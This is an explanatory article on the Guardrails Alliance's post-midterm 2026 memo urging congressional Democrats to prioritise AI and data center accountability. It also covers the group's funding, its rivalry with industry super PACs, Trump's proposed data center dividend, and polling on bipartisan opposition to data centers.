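# The Guardrails Alliance memo urging Democrats to prioritize AI and data center accountability

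## Who sent the memo, to whom, and after which election

In November 2026 the Guardrails Alliance, a political committee allied with the Democratic Party, sent a memo to every Democratic office in the US House of Representatives and Senate. Democrats had just won majorities in both chambers in the midterm elections of 3 November. The group urged them to make accountability for the artificial intelligence (AI) industry and its data centers a key part of their message and of their plans for the Congress that convenes in January 2027. Data centers are buildings full of computer servers, and the largest new ones, which train and run AI models, can each use as much electricity as a city.

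The memo came to public attention on 13 November, when the energy and climate outlet Heatmap News published *How to Channel Voters’ Anxieties About Data Centers* (2026), Jael Holzman's interview with Guardrails Alliance co-founder Shaunna Thomas. (Common Dreams' *Shaunna Thomas*, an author page on a progressive news site, gives her title as executive director.) According to the interview, the memo was sent "after the midterms", which means within the ten days before the interview appeared. Holzman linked to the memo and quoted its description as a "playbook for how to understand and channel anxieties about AI and data centers". Much of it consists of "key narratives", short claims about the AI industry that it advises Democrats to repeat.

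Much of the research behind the memo predates the 2026 midterm results, although its title presents it as lessons from that election. Thomas told Holzman that the key narratives came out of polling and focus groups during the primaries and the run-up to the general election, including focus groups in Michigan, Ohio and Iowa in August and September. The advice had also circulated on the left for months. Common Dreams' *Big AI is Blitzing Washington*, an opinion piece published before the election, had already told Democratic leaders to stop playing both sides on AI and take on the industry's lobbyists. After the election, the memo took this argument to a new audience, the people about to run Congress.

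### The super PAC and the group whose name is on the memo

A political action committee (PAC) collects money to spend on elections. An ordinary PAC can donate limited amounts to candidates. A super PAC cannot donate to candidates or coordinate its spending with them, but it can raise and spend unlimited amounts, mostly on advertising. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) lists super PACs in *PAC Table 3a* (2026) under their official name, "independent expenditure-only political committee". An independent expenditure is money a group spends to urge people to vote for or against a candidate without coordinating with any campaign. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) traces the freedom to raise and spend without limit to the Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Citizens United v. FEC*.

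Holzman attributes the memo to the Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC, but the document carries the name of Guardrails Action, an affiliated advocacy group, and is posted on that group's website. Such pairs are common in American politics, mostly because of disclosure rules. A super PAC must disclose its donors to the government. A nonprofit under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code does not have to disclose individual donors, and in theory it exists to advocate on issues, which includes running polls and holding educational events. It can also give money to a super PAC, which keeps the original donors hidden. Critics call such funding dark money. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) treats super PACs and dark money groups as the two main channels through which corporations and the very rich have influenced elections since 2010.

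Both of the larger networks that spend on AI policy have a group of this kind. Leading the Future, which opposes strict regulation, has Build American AI. Public First, which favors regulation and gets much of its money from the AI company Anthropic, has Public First Action. In *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*, Transformer calculated that Public First Action had moved at least $5.5 million from undisclosed donors to super PACs, and found this ironic because the group campaigns for transparency.

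Guardrails Action looks like the same arrangement. Its name follows the pattern, and a memo to Congress is a normal thing for a 501(c)(4) to produce, but this evidence is too weak to state the group's legal form as fact. If Guardrails Action is a 501(c)(4), the public has no right to learn who paid for the memo or for the polling that carries the group's name. That would be awkward for an organization whose mission statement begins with the instruction to follow the money. The Guardrails Alliance's "about" page lists its first task as publishing the donor networks behind AI deregulation and naming the politicians who benefit.

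In practice the two names seem to cover one operation. Thomas answered for the document throughout the interview.

### Founders and backers

Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix, both Democratic organizers, launched the Guardrails Alliance on Thursday 18 June 2026. According to The Next Web's *A $5M tech-worker PAC is taking on Big Tech's $100M war chest* (2026), its money came from tech employees, labor unions and parents. The group says it is not against technology and that AI could be good for people if there are rules and a government that answers to the public. It describes its coalition as union members worried about their jobs, parents worried about their children, AI safety researchers, and progressives with a long record of fighting corporate power. It tracks donors and promises to support candidates who will pass AI safety rules and to build a grassroots movement.

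It is unclear how grassroots the Guardrails Alliance is. Slashdot's *New Super PAC Aims to Rally Tech Workers to Help Limit AI* quotes a TechCrunch launch report, which says the group positions itself as a populist movement running on small donations from workers in the AI boom. But professional organizers founded it and unions supplied part of its first money, so small donations may be more a goal than its actual source of funding. Its ties to tech workers do appear to be real. Curi (2026), in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*, credits it with an instrumental role in rallying them. In September, after pressure from tech workers, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, withdrew a $25 million donation from Leading the Future.

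The Guardrails Alliance was founded to fight Leading the Future, a network of super PACs funded mainly by Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The network had raised more than $140 million by October. Citation Needed, a project that tracks political spending, describes the network's chief aim as a single federal framework for AI that would preempt, or override, stronger state rules.

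Preemption explains why the two sides can sound so alike. Curi notes that Leading the Future says it supports federal regulation. It can say so without contradiction, because a light federal law that cancelled strict state laws would leave the industry with fewer rules than it has now. President Trump has tried to achieve some of the same effect without Congress. *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) describes his December 2025 executive order, which told his administration to sue states that regulate AI and to withhold federal funds from them. Lawsuits and funding threats are slower and less certain than a statute, and only Congress can settle the matter outright. That is a large part of why both sides cared who would control Congress.

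At the launch, Thomas described the group to the New York Times as a political home for people who think the anti-regulation wing of the AI industry is trying to buy elections, but said, "This is not about matching them dollar for dollar." A more partisan remark to the same paper, quoted by Blavity, was about stopping an "autocratic takeover" by the Trump administration and the tech sector. The group therefore came to the election with a view of what was wrong and who was responsible, and its reading of the results deserves the same caution as any other advocate's.

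### What the group raised and spent

At its launch the group had about $5 million. The Next Web, citing the New York Times, and the TechCrunch passage on Slashdot both say that it wanted to raise $15 million in the 2026 election cycle. Blavity, which also relied on TechCrunch, says "at least another $15 million", which would have meant a total of $20 million or more. The lower figure is safer because two accounts agree on it and Blavity's "another" does not appear in the TechCrunch wording that Slashdot reproduces.

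A month later, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that the Guardrails Alliance had listed nearly $400,000 in cash on hand in the July disclosures, less than a tenth of the $5 million described as "at its disposal" at launch. The two figures don't necessarily contradict each other, because cash on hand excludes pledges, money already spent, and anything held by an affiliate such as Guardrails Action. But the $5 million was evidently not all in the super PAC's bank account.

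The first large expense that reporters noted was $250,000 in June for Alex Bores, a New York state lawmaker who lost a Democratic primary for a House seat. In October, Curi reported the group's first ad purchases of the general election, worth $1.2 million, for digital, YouTube and streaming television. The ads targeted three candidates backed by Leading the Future: Republicans Aaron Flint in Montana and Jay Feely in Arizona, and Jimmy Gomez, a sitting Democratic congressman from Los Angeles whose opponent was the democratic socialist Angela Gonzales-Torres.

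Flint and Gomez both lost. Reports differ on how much the group spent on those two races, although they trace back to the same TechCrunch article. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports more than $1 million across the two campaigns, plus $300,000 in support of Gonzales-Torres. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports more than $1 million against each man. The first version fits the group's October plan to spend $1.2 million on three races much better. The second would have required the group to nearly double its budget in the last four weeks.

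If the first version is right, the spending that reporters itemized totals a little over $1.5 million. This is a minimum, since the press does not list every ad purchase, and only the group's Federal Election Commission filings could show the full amount. Even so, the Guardrails Alliance operates on a much smaller scale than the networks around it. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports at least $54 million in spending by Leading the Future and more than $63 million by Public First.

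The Gomez race also qualifies the description "Democrat-allied". The group wants Democrats in power, but it will spend money to unseat a Democrat it considers too close to the industry. If the memo went to all House Democratic offices, Gomez, who stays in office until January, received it too. Other members almost certainly knew what had happened in that race. A super PAC has no vote in Congress and no formal place in the party, so members read its memos partly because of a record like this, even a short one.

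### The election and the new Congress

Democrats won both the House and the Senate from Republicans in the 3 November election. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, a Politico report by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, describes a wave that carried Democrats to victory in places that had seemed out of reach, including Texas and South Carolina. Darline Graham, South Carolina's Republican senator, lost even though Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024. In Ohio, former senator Sherrod Brown defeated the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, whom he had called "the face of data centers".

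AI was one of several grievances behind the landslide, which makes it easy for any group to claim the result as its own. Newton (2026), in *The AI backlash needs a plan*, reports that voters in exit polls were angry about gas and grocery prices, the conflict with Iran, and corruption in the administration, and calls hostility to the tech industry a second "thread of discontent". Popular Information's *Pretend I'm on the ballot* emphasizes corruption, which Jon Ossoff in Georgia, James Talarico in Texas and Abdul El-Sayed in Michigan had made central to their winning campaigns.

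Data center opponents most readily cite the Texas governor's race, in which Gina Hinojosa unseated Greg Abbott after promising an immediate moratorium on new data centers. A moratorium is a temporary halt, unlike a ban, which has no end date. It can last until a fixed date or until a condition is met, such as the passage of safety rules, and in this debate it usually applies only to new construction. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, announced a one-year moratorium in 2026. In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have introduced a bill for a national one.

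The new majorities do not take their seats until January 2027, and Trump remains president after that. The memo therefore reached Democratic offices while the party was deciding how to use its power, and some of the recipients needed little persuading. On election day, Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, called for House Democrats to make protection from "AI billionaires" a top priority, and Senator Ed Markey soon joked about how many subpoenas the party would print. The leadership's position was less clear. Common Dreams' *Democrats Should Get Behind a National AI Data Center Moratorium*, an opinion piece from the campaign's last weeks, complained that the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, had not yet organized a common position on data centers and was still meeting with AI executives.

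## What the memo argues and what it means by accountability

The memo is titled *A Playbook: Artificial Intelligence, Political Power, Lessons from the 2026 Midterms*. This account relies on Holzman's short description of it in Heatmap News and on Thomas's answers in the same interview. Besides the memo's main recommendation and key narratives, Holzman describes only its claim that the push against data centers could help Democrats build more lasting political power. Most of the reasoning comes from Thomas, who spoke after the memo went out and may have gone further than its text.

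### The key narratives

The group says the key narratives are what voters who care about these issues want to hear from politicians. One example Thomas gave casts the "AI oligarchs" and the politicians allied with them as badly at odds with what a "supermajority" of Americans want. The memo provides sample messaging under that narrative. Thomas said the language reflects the sentiment and tone of focus group members once they started discussing their real concerns.

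The example doesn't mention data centers or any policy. It presents the industry and some politicians as at odds with the public. A Democrat can use it in a district where no data center is planned, and without backing a moratorium or a particular bill. That suits a party that hasn't agreed on a policy, but it also lets politicians repeat the line without acting on it.

Whether "supermajority" is accurate depends on the poll question. The Guardrails Alliance's *Who we are* page cites a finding that 69% of voters think AI development should not be left to a small group of tech companies, but it puts opposition to new data centers in people's own area at 49%. The 49% figure now looks low, since The Western Journal's *'Pay the Community'* reports an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos that found 72% opposed.

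The group used language similar to the memo's before the election. In the summer opinion piece in Common Dreams, which refers to "our team at Guardrails", it wrote that voters "are not waiting to be convinced that Big AI has too much power". In October, Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* quoted Thomas saying that the billionaires who control the technology "aren't looking out for us".

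The summer piece is also more specific about who the industry's political allies are, and several are Democrats. It names Chris Lehane, a veteran of the Clinton White House who is now OpenAI's chief global affairs officer and had a part in setting up Leading the Future. It names Ann O'Leary, once chief of staff to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, and now an OpenAI vice president, and Josh Vlasto, a former press secretary to Senator Chuck Schumer who helps run Leading the Future. Many of the memo's recipients probably know these people. (The piece is less careful with arithmetic. It says that 234 AI lobbyists come to about one for every 1.5 members of Congress. With 535 members, the figure is one for every 2.3.)

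### The argument in steps

Put together from Holzman's summary and Thomas's answers, the argument runs as follows.

1. Opposition to data centers crosses party lines. Thomas called the backlash "one of the most bipartisan political issues of our time".
2. The opposition concerns who holds power over AI, as well as noise, electricity rates and other local nuisances. This also comes from Thomas.
3. Voters distrust politicians allied with the industry. Thomas said so, and the narrative about oligarchs and their allies assumes it.
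4. Democrats who take up the issue can build political power that lasts. Holzman reports this as the group's claim in the memo.
5. Democrats should therefore make accountability for AI and data centers a priority in the new Congress. This is the memo's main recommendation.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise. If people object only to noise, water use and higher bills, a quieter building with its own power supply would satisfy them, and their anger would fade as each local dispute ended, leaving a party little to build on. But if they object to who makes the decisions, the anger can outlast any one project and spread to places with no data center. Thomas said the group asked Republicans and Democrats about this, and that people most opposed the data centers specifically for AI. University of Virginia researchers reached a similar view in the National Security Institute's *Data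 Center Opinion Monitor* (2026). They describe a randomized experiment that compared data centers with warehouses, landfills and nuclear plants, and conclude that people judge data centers as a stand-in for the whole AI industry.

The first and fourth premises are in tension. If Republican voters are just as angry, Republican candidates can run against data centers too. Bipartisan anger helps Democrats only if voters think Democrats are more likely to act on it. Thomas points to Trump, saying voters see an "unholy alliance" between his administration and Big Tech. That contrast holds as long as Trump sides with the industry and Democrats don't, so it weakens each time a Democrat takes the industry's money. In the October poll by Guardrails Action and the progressive polling firm Data for Progress, about three-quarters of likely voters in three states said AI super PAC funding would make them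 less likely to support a candidate, a finding not limited to Republican candidates.

Thomas predicted that tech companies would now claim they had always been Democrats and had always favored regulation, while supporting rules that leave their power unchecked. If she is right, Democrats will have to reject industry-backed rules that closely resemble the ones they asked for.

The last step also requires comparing the issue with others, which neither Holzman nor Thomas does. An issue can be popular and win votes, and still matter less than health care or grocery prices to a party with limited time. The Common Dreams piece offered a partial answer, warning that the fight over AI policy would soon be over if Democrats stayed out of it, and that an industry able to crush its critics in elections would also shut down debate. That is a reason to act now, whatever the effect on votes. The piece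 also urged the party to put its money and its midterm strategy behind campaigners such as the Guardrails team, so the group stood to gain if Democrats agreed.

### What "accountability" covers

Thomas uses "accountability" more broadly than its ordinary sense of having to answer for what you have done. When Holzman asked what accountability or guardrails look like to voters, Thomas's answers included at least four demands, and a law could meet any one of them without meeting the others.

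One demand is consent to construction. Thomas said the election showed frustration with "the forcing without consent of new technology" and of the infrastructure behind it. For data centers, consent means that people near a proposed site have some control over it, but the amount of control can vary widely. Thomas said federal policymakers are working on ways to put local people in charge of "when, how, or if data centers get built", though only control over "if" amounts to a veto. The Contrarian's *Memo to Democrats*, an essay by a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, cites two proposals that would let communities reject a project: Representative Ro Khanna's "Data Center Bill of Rights" and James Talarico's plan for Texas. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) takes a softer position, treating consent largely as a way to bargain. Its president, Brad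 Carson, wants towns to understand their leverage so that they get more benefits.

Thomas also wants limits on the companies' power. She mentioned their campaign spending and their ability to push aside state and local governments, but not their market share. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, made much the same case earlier. It described investment in AI as "hoarding power for the few" and urged advocates to tie the issue to economic populism. Its proposed remedies include antitrust enforcement and restrictions on the data that companies may collect and reuse.

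On safety, Thomas called for "democratic governance over the technology itself before its deployment". AI Now's nearest equivalent is testing in advance to establish that a system works as intended and does no other harm. It rightly lists such testing separately from antitrust. A monopoly could pass every safety test, and small rivals could release dangerous systems, perhaps with less testing because they were racing one another.

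The fourth demand, and the last that Thomas lists, is a share of the wealth. Thomas said there is broad support for taxing billionaires and the heads of AI companies, raising the minimum wage and strengthening the safety net. On its own page, the Guardrails Alliance says the real question is whether the people AI affects "will have any say" in how it changes the world. Sharing the wealth could make many people better off, but it would not directly give them a say, as consent, limits on power and safety rules would.

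### Why wealth comes last

Thomas described safety as step one and the distribution of wealth as step two. She based this order on the focus groups, where she said voters did not want to discuss who gets the money from AI without also discussing who holds the power, and did not want to be bribed into accepting faster AI.

There is also a strategic reason, though Thomas did not spell it out. People can bargain only while they can still refuse. If they take the money first, the companies get their buildings and their market position, and the public has less to trade for safety rules later. Anyone who receives regular payments from the industry also gains an interest in its growth. And a company with enough influence over government may be able to reduce the payments once the opposition has faded.

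The drawback of this order is that a safety law could take years, especially since Trump can veto it, and someone who loses a job to AI next year will need income before Congress decides who governs the technology. In the October poll, about three-quarters of respondents supported a guaranteed jobs program for people laid off because of AI, and a similar share supported guaranteed health care for them. Thomas herself said that people had mixed views of specific policies and that the country has not debated the concentration of wealth and power enough. Her two steps make more sense as advice about what to discuss first than as evidence that voters would reject help until safety laws pass.

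### Slowing data centers to slow AI

Data centers are the part of the AI industry that a county board can stop. Thomas told Holzman that the public sees slowing them down "as a mechanism for slowing down the project of AI generally". The reasoning is that companies train and run their models in these buildings, so fewer buildings mean less computing power. The *Who we are* page says that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 48 projects worth $156 billion last year, and that developers canceled a record 20 in the first quarter of 2026.

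Opposing individual data centers is a blunt way to slow AI. A delayed project may still go ahead, a developer that loses in one county can apply in the next, and companies can get more out of the computers they already have. A national moratorium would at least stop projects from moving between counties. Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* (2026) reports that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez argued in March that their moratorium would give lawmakers time to understand the risks of AI and to protect workers and democracy. Construction would resume once national safeguards were in place, so the moratorium would also put pressure on Congress to write them.

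Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, objected that the bill would help hand China the lead in AI. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group that also opposed the bill, pointed out that data centers also serve banks, telehealth and online shopping, and warned of slower services and higher costs. This objection is weaker against a rule covering only the largest AI sites, but such a rule would need a workable way to tell them apart from other data centers.

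Thomas did not endorse a moratorium in the interview. She said that how to slow things down "remains an open question". Slowing AI down can also conflict with local consent, because a town with a real choice might approve a data center that would speed AI up. So far, enough places have said no that advocates have rarely had to choose between the two goals.

### Trump's payments to host communities

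Trump wants companies to win towns over with money. The Bitcoin Policy Institute, a think tank, was an early champion of the idea. It is modeled on Alaska's Permanent Fund, which pays residents out of the state's oil, gas and mineral royalties. Heatmap published *The Case for a Data Center Dividend*, an interview with the institute's Sam Lyman, on 18 September 2026. Eleven days later, Trump hosted technology executives at the White House and told reporters that people who live near data centers could get a dividend and teachers a bonus. The New Republic's *Trump Promises to Hand Out More Cash* noted that he did not say how much people would get or how he would make it happen.

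On 21 October Trump went further, writing on Truth Social that companies that want popular data centers should pay a "dividend" to the community or individuals in it. He also said he was requiring large new data centers to make their own electricity and to give or sell the surplus to the local community or the grid. According to the Greek report *Ο Τραμπ ζητά «μέρισμα» από τα data centers προς τις τοπικές κοινότητες* (InfoCom, 2026), no executive order or regulation accompanied the posts, although a White House account presented them as a mandate. The dividend is so far a suggestion to companies, and Trump did not specify how large the payments would be, who would get them or who would enforce them. That same month, federal energy regulators rejected efforts to make data centers on the country's largest grid secure their own power.

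Trump supports it because he says host towns benefit from data centers and residents should share in the gains directly. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Keeps Embracing Data Centers Even as They Become Toxic*, an Associated Press report, quotes him calling the jobs and tax revenue "enormous". In the October post, he said he had watched unpopular data centers become "extremely popular when a financial deal is struck". Some in the industry are open to the idea. TechRadar's *Trump says data centers should pay locals to get them on side* quotes Marc Boroditsky, an executive at the data center company Nebius, who said it was "not crazy" to consider and that taxes and spending on education already work as a kind of dividend.

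Some evidence supports Trump's side. For the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project*, the University of Virginia researchers asked people who opposed a local data center, or had no opinion, what payment would win their support. The median answer was $10,000, though 22% would require more than $1 million. So about half of them named $10,000 or less, which a developer might actually pay.

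In *Data Center Developers Can’t Pay People Enough to Accept Them*, Holzman reports on a second survey, a Heatmap Pro poll of 2,500 registered voters from the first half of October. By contrast, a majority in this poll said no one-time payment would get them to accept a data center nearby. Among those who would take the money, the median amount was again about $10,000. The average was $146,000 because a number of people entered the maximum of $999,999.

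Oddly, the Virginia survey got the friendlier result even though it left out existing supporters. The wording may explain some of the gap. Heatmap offered "no amount" as an answer, which makes it easy to refuse on principle, while the Virginia researchers asked people to name a price. Neither survey involved real money. Lyman objected to Heatmap's question because it described a single payment. He wants dividends that continue "in perpetuity" and give people, especially in rural areas, a stake in the AI economy.

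Real offers have gone badly in at least two places. In June, NorthPoint Development promised $10,000 to each eligible household in Hazle Township, Pennsylvania, where it plans a campus linked to Amazon. It would pay the households once the first building was ready for use, probably in late 2027. The full package was $165 million, including $7 million a year for the township over 15 years, which leaves $60 million, enough for at most 6,000 household grants. Residents won a court order that halted construction, and the township imposed a moratorium. "I call it a bribe," one retired neighbor told Agence France-Presse. TechRadar reports that residents also feared the money would set people living beside the campus against those farther away who accepted it. In a television interview in October, Trump cited a $10,000 payment, the same amount as the Hazle offer.

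The developer Catellus made Frederick County, Maryland, a different kind of offer, worth $110 million in benefits, including $30 million to renovate an elementary school and $40 million toward a community center. The county announced the deal on 1 September. Thirteen days later, after a public outcry, the county executive rejected it and extended a moratorium on applications. In De Soto, Kansas, according to Holzman, Digital Realty is offering neighbors $1,000 a year in tax credits for ten years, and the response has been mixed. Three cases can't show that payments never work, especially since a town that quietly took the money would get less news coverage. But the Frederick case suggests that the problem isn't limited to cash payments to individuals.

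Thomas argues that voters hear the offer as a bribe. She said focus group members saw it as a short-term reward for accepting a technology that they did not trust and that they believed would concentrate wealth and power. She added that Trump's support made the reaction worse, because voters judge an idea partly by who is behind it. That part is hard to check because the focus groups she described took place in August and September, and press accounts trace Trump's public comments on the dividend back only to 29 September, though she may have had later sessions in mind. If Trump is the problem, a Democratic governor could do better with the same offer, but a different messenger won't help much if people object to the trade itself.

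A town can consent to a project by accepting compensation, but only if it is free to refuse. Trump's post told companies to "MAKE DEALS, and get them built", which treats construction as settled and leaves only the price to discuss. Frederick County had the power to refuse the offer it received, and it did. Carson's advice to use local leverage depends on towns having that power.

However, neither a payment nor a local vote can settle the larger complaint. Ten thousand dollars might make up for noise or a spoiled view. But if people are worried about jobs across the country, chatbots in children's lives or the political power of a few companies, the households around one site can't accept those risks on everyone's behalf. Trump's approach could work, at the right price, to the extent that opposition is about local nuisance, but Thomas is betting that much of it is about these broader concerns.

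### The data dividend

Thomas distinguished Trump's proposal from a "data dividend", which she said was "more of what we're talking about". Trump's proposal would pay people who live near a data center in return for accepting it. A data dividend would give the public some of the wealth that comes from the use of AI products, as payment for the data people have already contributed. They would receive it wherever they live, without having to approve anything.

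Alaska's fund is arguably a better model for a data dividend than for Trump's version. Alaskans share in the royalties because the resource belongs to the state, whether or not they live near a well or agreed to one. A data dividend would likewise treat the public's data as a common resource that companies should pay to use.

Thomas left the details open, including who would pay, how much, and whether people who contributed more data would get more. As with the payments Lyman wants, if the checks grow with the use of AI, everyone who receives them has a reason to want more of it. Thomas therefore said that any such payment has to come with policies that put the technology under democratic control before companies deploy it.

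## How far opposition crosses party lines and what it is about

The memo begins by arguing that opposition to data centers crosses party lines and concerns control over AI as well as noise and bills. The Guardrails Alliance looked for evidence in Michigan, Ohio and Iowa, through its focus groups and a poll that its affiliate co-sponsored and released on 8 October. Pollsters unconnected to the group asked about the same subjects all year.

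### The focus groups

A focus group, a guided conversation with a few people, can show how participants reason and what words they use, but not how many others agree. Thomas did not tell Heatmap News how many people took part, how they were recruited, or how many were Republicans.

The people Thomas described were less hostile to AI than the memo's line about "AI oligarchs" might suggest. They generally accepted that AI could bring some benefit to their lives, and they were open to using it, but all of them had some concern about how fast companies were developing it. They often mentioned the environment when they talked about data centers, and some worried that AI could replace teachers.

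They had little confidence in either AI companies or government regulators. They trusted state regulators more than federal ones, and Thomas said they were "deeply opposed" to federal preemption because they saw more evidence of democracy working in the states. This view helps the Guardrails Alliance in its fight with Leading the Future, but it complicates the memo's call for Congress to act. Thomas responded that voters want federal rules but doubt they will get them.

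Other polls found similar distrust. FiftyPlusOne's *Americans want AI for work, but oppose data centers near home* cites a Fox News poll from late January in which 63% of voters had little or no confidence that the federal government could regulate AI properly. In early February, before much of the year's rise in opposition, the climate advocacy group Climate Power showed people random pairs of political actors and asked which they would trust more to protect communities from data centers. According to its *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, and Pollution* (2026), "your governor" won 66% of these match-ups, Democrats in Congress 48%, the Trump administration 44% and Republicans in Congress 43%. Congressional Democrats therefore had only a small advantage on an issue that the memo wants them to make their own.

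### The three-state poll

Guardrails Action and Data for Progress surveyed more than 3,000 likely voters. If they divided the sample evenly among the states, each state had about 1,000 respondents. The margin of error would then be roughly three points for a whole state and larger for one party within it. Common Dreams (2026) reported the main results but not the sampling method or the full question wording.

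About 85% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned about AI companies and tech executives spending to influence the midterms. About 72% were concerned about money from AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobbying group. About three in five Republicans said AI super PAC funding would make them less likely to support a candidate, compared with three-quarters of all respondents. In the three states, 65%, 61% and 60% of respondents agreed that AI could eventually pose a risk to human survival, as did 59%, 60% and 54% of Republicans. Slightly fewer called AI a threat to American democracy.

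These results support the third step of the memo's argument, that distrust of the industry's political money crosses party lines. They are weaker evidence that opposition to data centers does too, because none of them is about data centers.

The choice of states may also have affected the results. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* puts opposition to local data centers at 76% in the Midwest, 75% in the South, 68% in the East and 63% in the West. The group tested its messages in one of the two regions with the most opposition, so Democrats in California or Oregon might find their voters less opposed.

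### What a sponsor can distort

A poll's sponsor has little influence over whether the sample resembles the electorate, because the polling firm normally decides whom to contact and how to weight the answers. The sponsor has much more say in which topics the poll covers, how the questions describe them, and which results are published.

The question about human survival is a good example. In the same month, ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked a national sample to rate the risk that the growth of AI would lead to human extinction. According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 33% called it a high risk. This is compatible with the three-state poll, since a person can think AI could eventually threaten humanity without thinking the risk is high. But the partisan split looks wider in the national poll, where 40% of Democrats and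 24% of Republicans saw a high risk. In the three states, Republicans were never more than six points below voters as a whole. The weaker statement in the three-state poll is easier for anyone to accept, which probably made the parties seem closer than they are.

People also tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them. Working Families Power, a progressive organizing group, found that 73% of working-class voters agreed that AI "should work for working people, not just make billionaires richer", but it's hard to identify an opposing position that someone might hold. The New Republic's *Democrats Are Missing a Huge Opportunity to Win Working-Class Voters* presents the result as one of several signs of an opening for the party.

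The way a question describes its subject can affect the answers even more. In early May, RMG Research told registered voters that data centers power the high-speed internet behind remote work, telehealth, streaming and smartphones, then asked about having one in their community. Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2026) shows 49% in favor and 40% opposed. In a Heatmap poll later that month, 71% were opposed. A politician's name can have a similar effect. FiftyPlusOne describes an experiment in which YouGov asked half its respondents about a government website for discounted drugs called TrumpRx.gov, and the other half about the same website without the name. Approval was 41% with the name and 57% without it.

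Comparisons within a poll are harder to distort than single figures. If the wording about "spending money to influence" an election raised concern about AI companies, it probably raised concern about AIPAC too, so the 13-point difference between them is more informative than the 85% alone. The finding that three-quarters of respondents would be "less likely" to support a candidate with AI money is weaker evidence, because a Republican who would never vote for a Democrat can give that answer about a Democrat without changing their vote.

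Independent polling on regulation largely supports the group's claims. The Program for Public Consultation (2026), a University of Maryland project, asked about AI programs that make decisions with a large effect on people, such as who gets a loan or a job. In Ohio, 78% of Republicans and 80% of Democrats wanted new programs of this kind to pass a government-designed test first. In Iowa, which like Ohio is one of the group's three states, the project's figures were 81% and 82%. The question mentioned privacy, security and bias as reasons for the test, which may have raised support, but respondents from both parties were given the same reasons. Such a test is close to what Thomas calls democratic governance before deployment.

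### The party split on data centers

No poll about data centers shows the parties that close together. Pollsters differ in whether they mention AI, how near they place the building, and whether they let people say they have no view. Gallup asked in March about a data center "to support artificial intelligence" in the respondent's area. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a phone survey of 1,397 adults that same month, which asked about an "AI data center" in their community. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports a June and July survey in which a quarter of people chose the neutral answer offered.

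Two other polls group respondents by their 2024 vote instead of by party. NewsGhana's *Seven In Ten Americans Now Oppose Nearby Data Centers* reports Heatmap's May poll of 4,118 registered voters. Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* covers a July poll by Politico and Public First, a polling company unrelated to the pro-regulation political network of the same name.

| Pollster, 2026 | Where the data center would be | All opposed | Democrats or Harris voters | Republicans or Trump voters | Gap in points |
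|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, March (strongly opposed only) | In your area | 48% | 56% | 39% | 17 |
| Quinnipiac, March | In your community | 65% | 78% | 56% | 22 |
| Heatmap, May | Near your home | 71% | 78% | 63% | 15 |
| Annenberg, June and July | In your area | 61% | 69% | 54% | 15 |
| Politico and Public First, July | Within 3 miles of home | not given | 53% | 33% | 20 |

Gallup found majorities opposed in every party group, so Public First is the only one of the five that did not find most Republicans or Trump voters opposed. Distance can't explain why the question with the shortest distance drew the least opposition, since FiftyPlusOne suggests that people become less supportive as the site gets closer. Public First's polls may leave more people undecided. In its January poll for Politico, 37% supported a local data center and 28% opposed one, leaving about a third on neither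 side.

"Bipartisan" fairly describes local opposition, although Democrats are consistently more opposed and feel more strongly about it. Opposition has followed the same upward trend in both parties. Heatmap recorded 42% opposition in September 2025, 51% in February and 71% in May. By mid-August it had reached 75%, with more than six in ten strongly opposed, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). In that poll, opposition exceeded support by 43 points among Republicans, 65 among independents and 75 among Democrats (TechRadar, 2026). Rural voters, who lean Republican, were opposed by 63 points. Common Dreams' *Major Swing District Poll Shows Voters Loathe AI Giants* reports similar results from a September Cook Political Report poll of 37 swing House districts, where 63% opposed an AI data center in their community and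 28% supported one.

Republicans are much less opposed to data centers outside their own area. In April, Change Research (2026) found that 53 to 55% of Republican voters opposed construction in their local area, but 47 to 52% supported it nationally. Only 23 or 24% of Democrats supported it nationally. The ABC, Post and Ipsos poll found the same pattern in October. iDNES.cz's *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra* reports that majorities of both parties opposed data centers near them, but 76% of Democrats and only about half of Republicans opposed new ones anywhere in the United States.

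Democrats would have majority support in both parties for a promise to give towns control over data center construction, at least where residents would use that control to refuse it. Republicans are roughly evenly divided on a national moratorium, which would also block projects in places they don't live.

The parties also differ over AI itself. In the same October poll, 51% of Republicans called AI good for society and 47% called it bad, while 63% of Democrats called it bad. Opinion also varies by subject. In an early February Echelon Insights survey cited by FiftyPlusOne, people expected AI to do more good than harm in business, work and shopping, but were much more negative about education and the cost of living.

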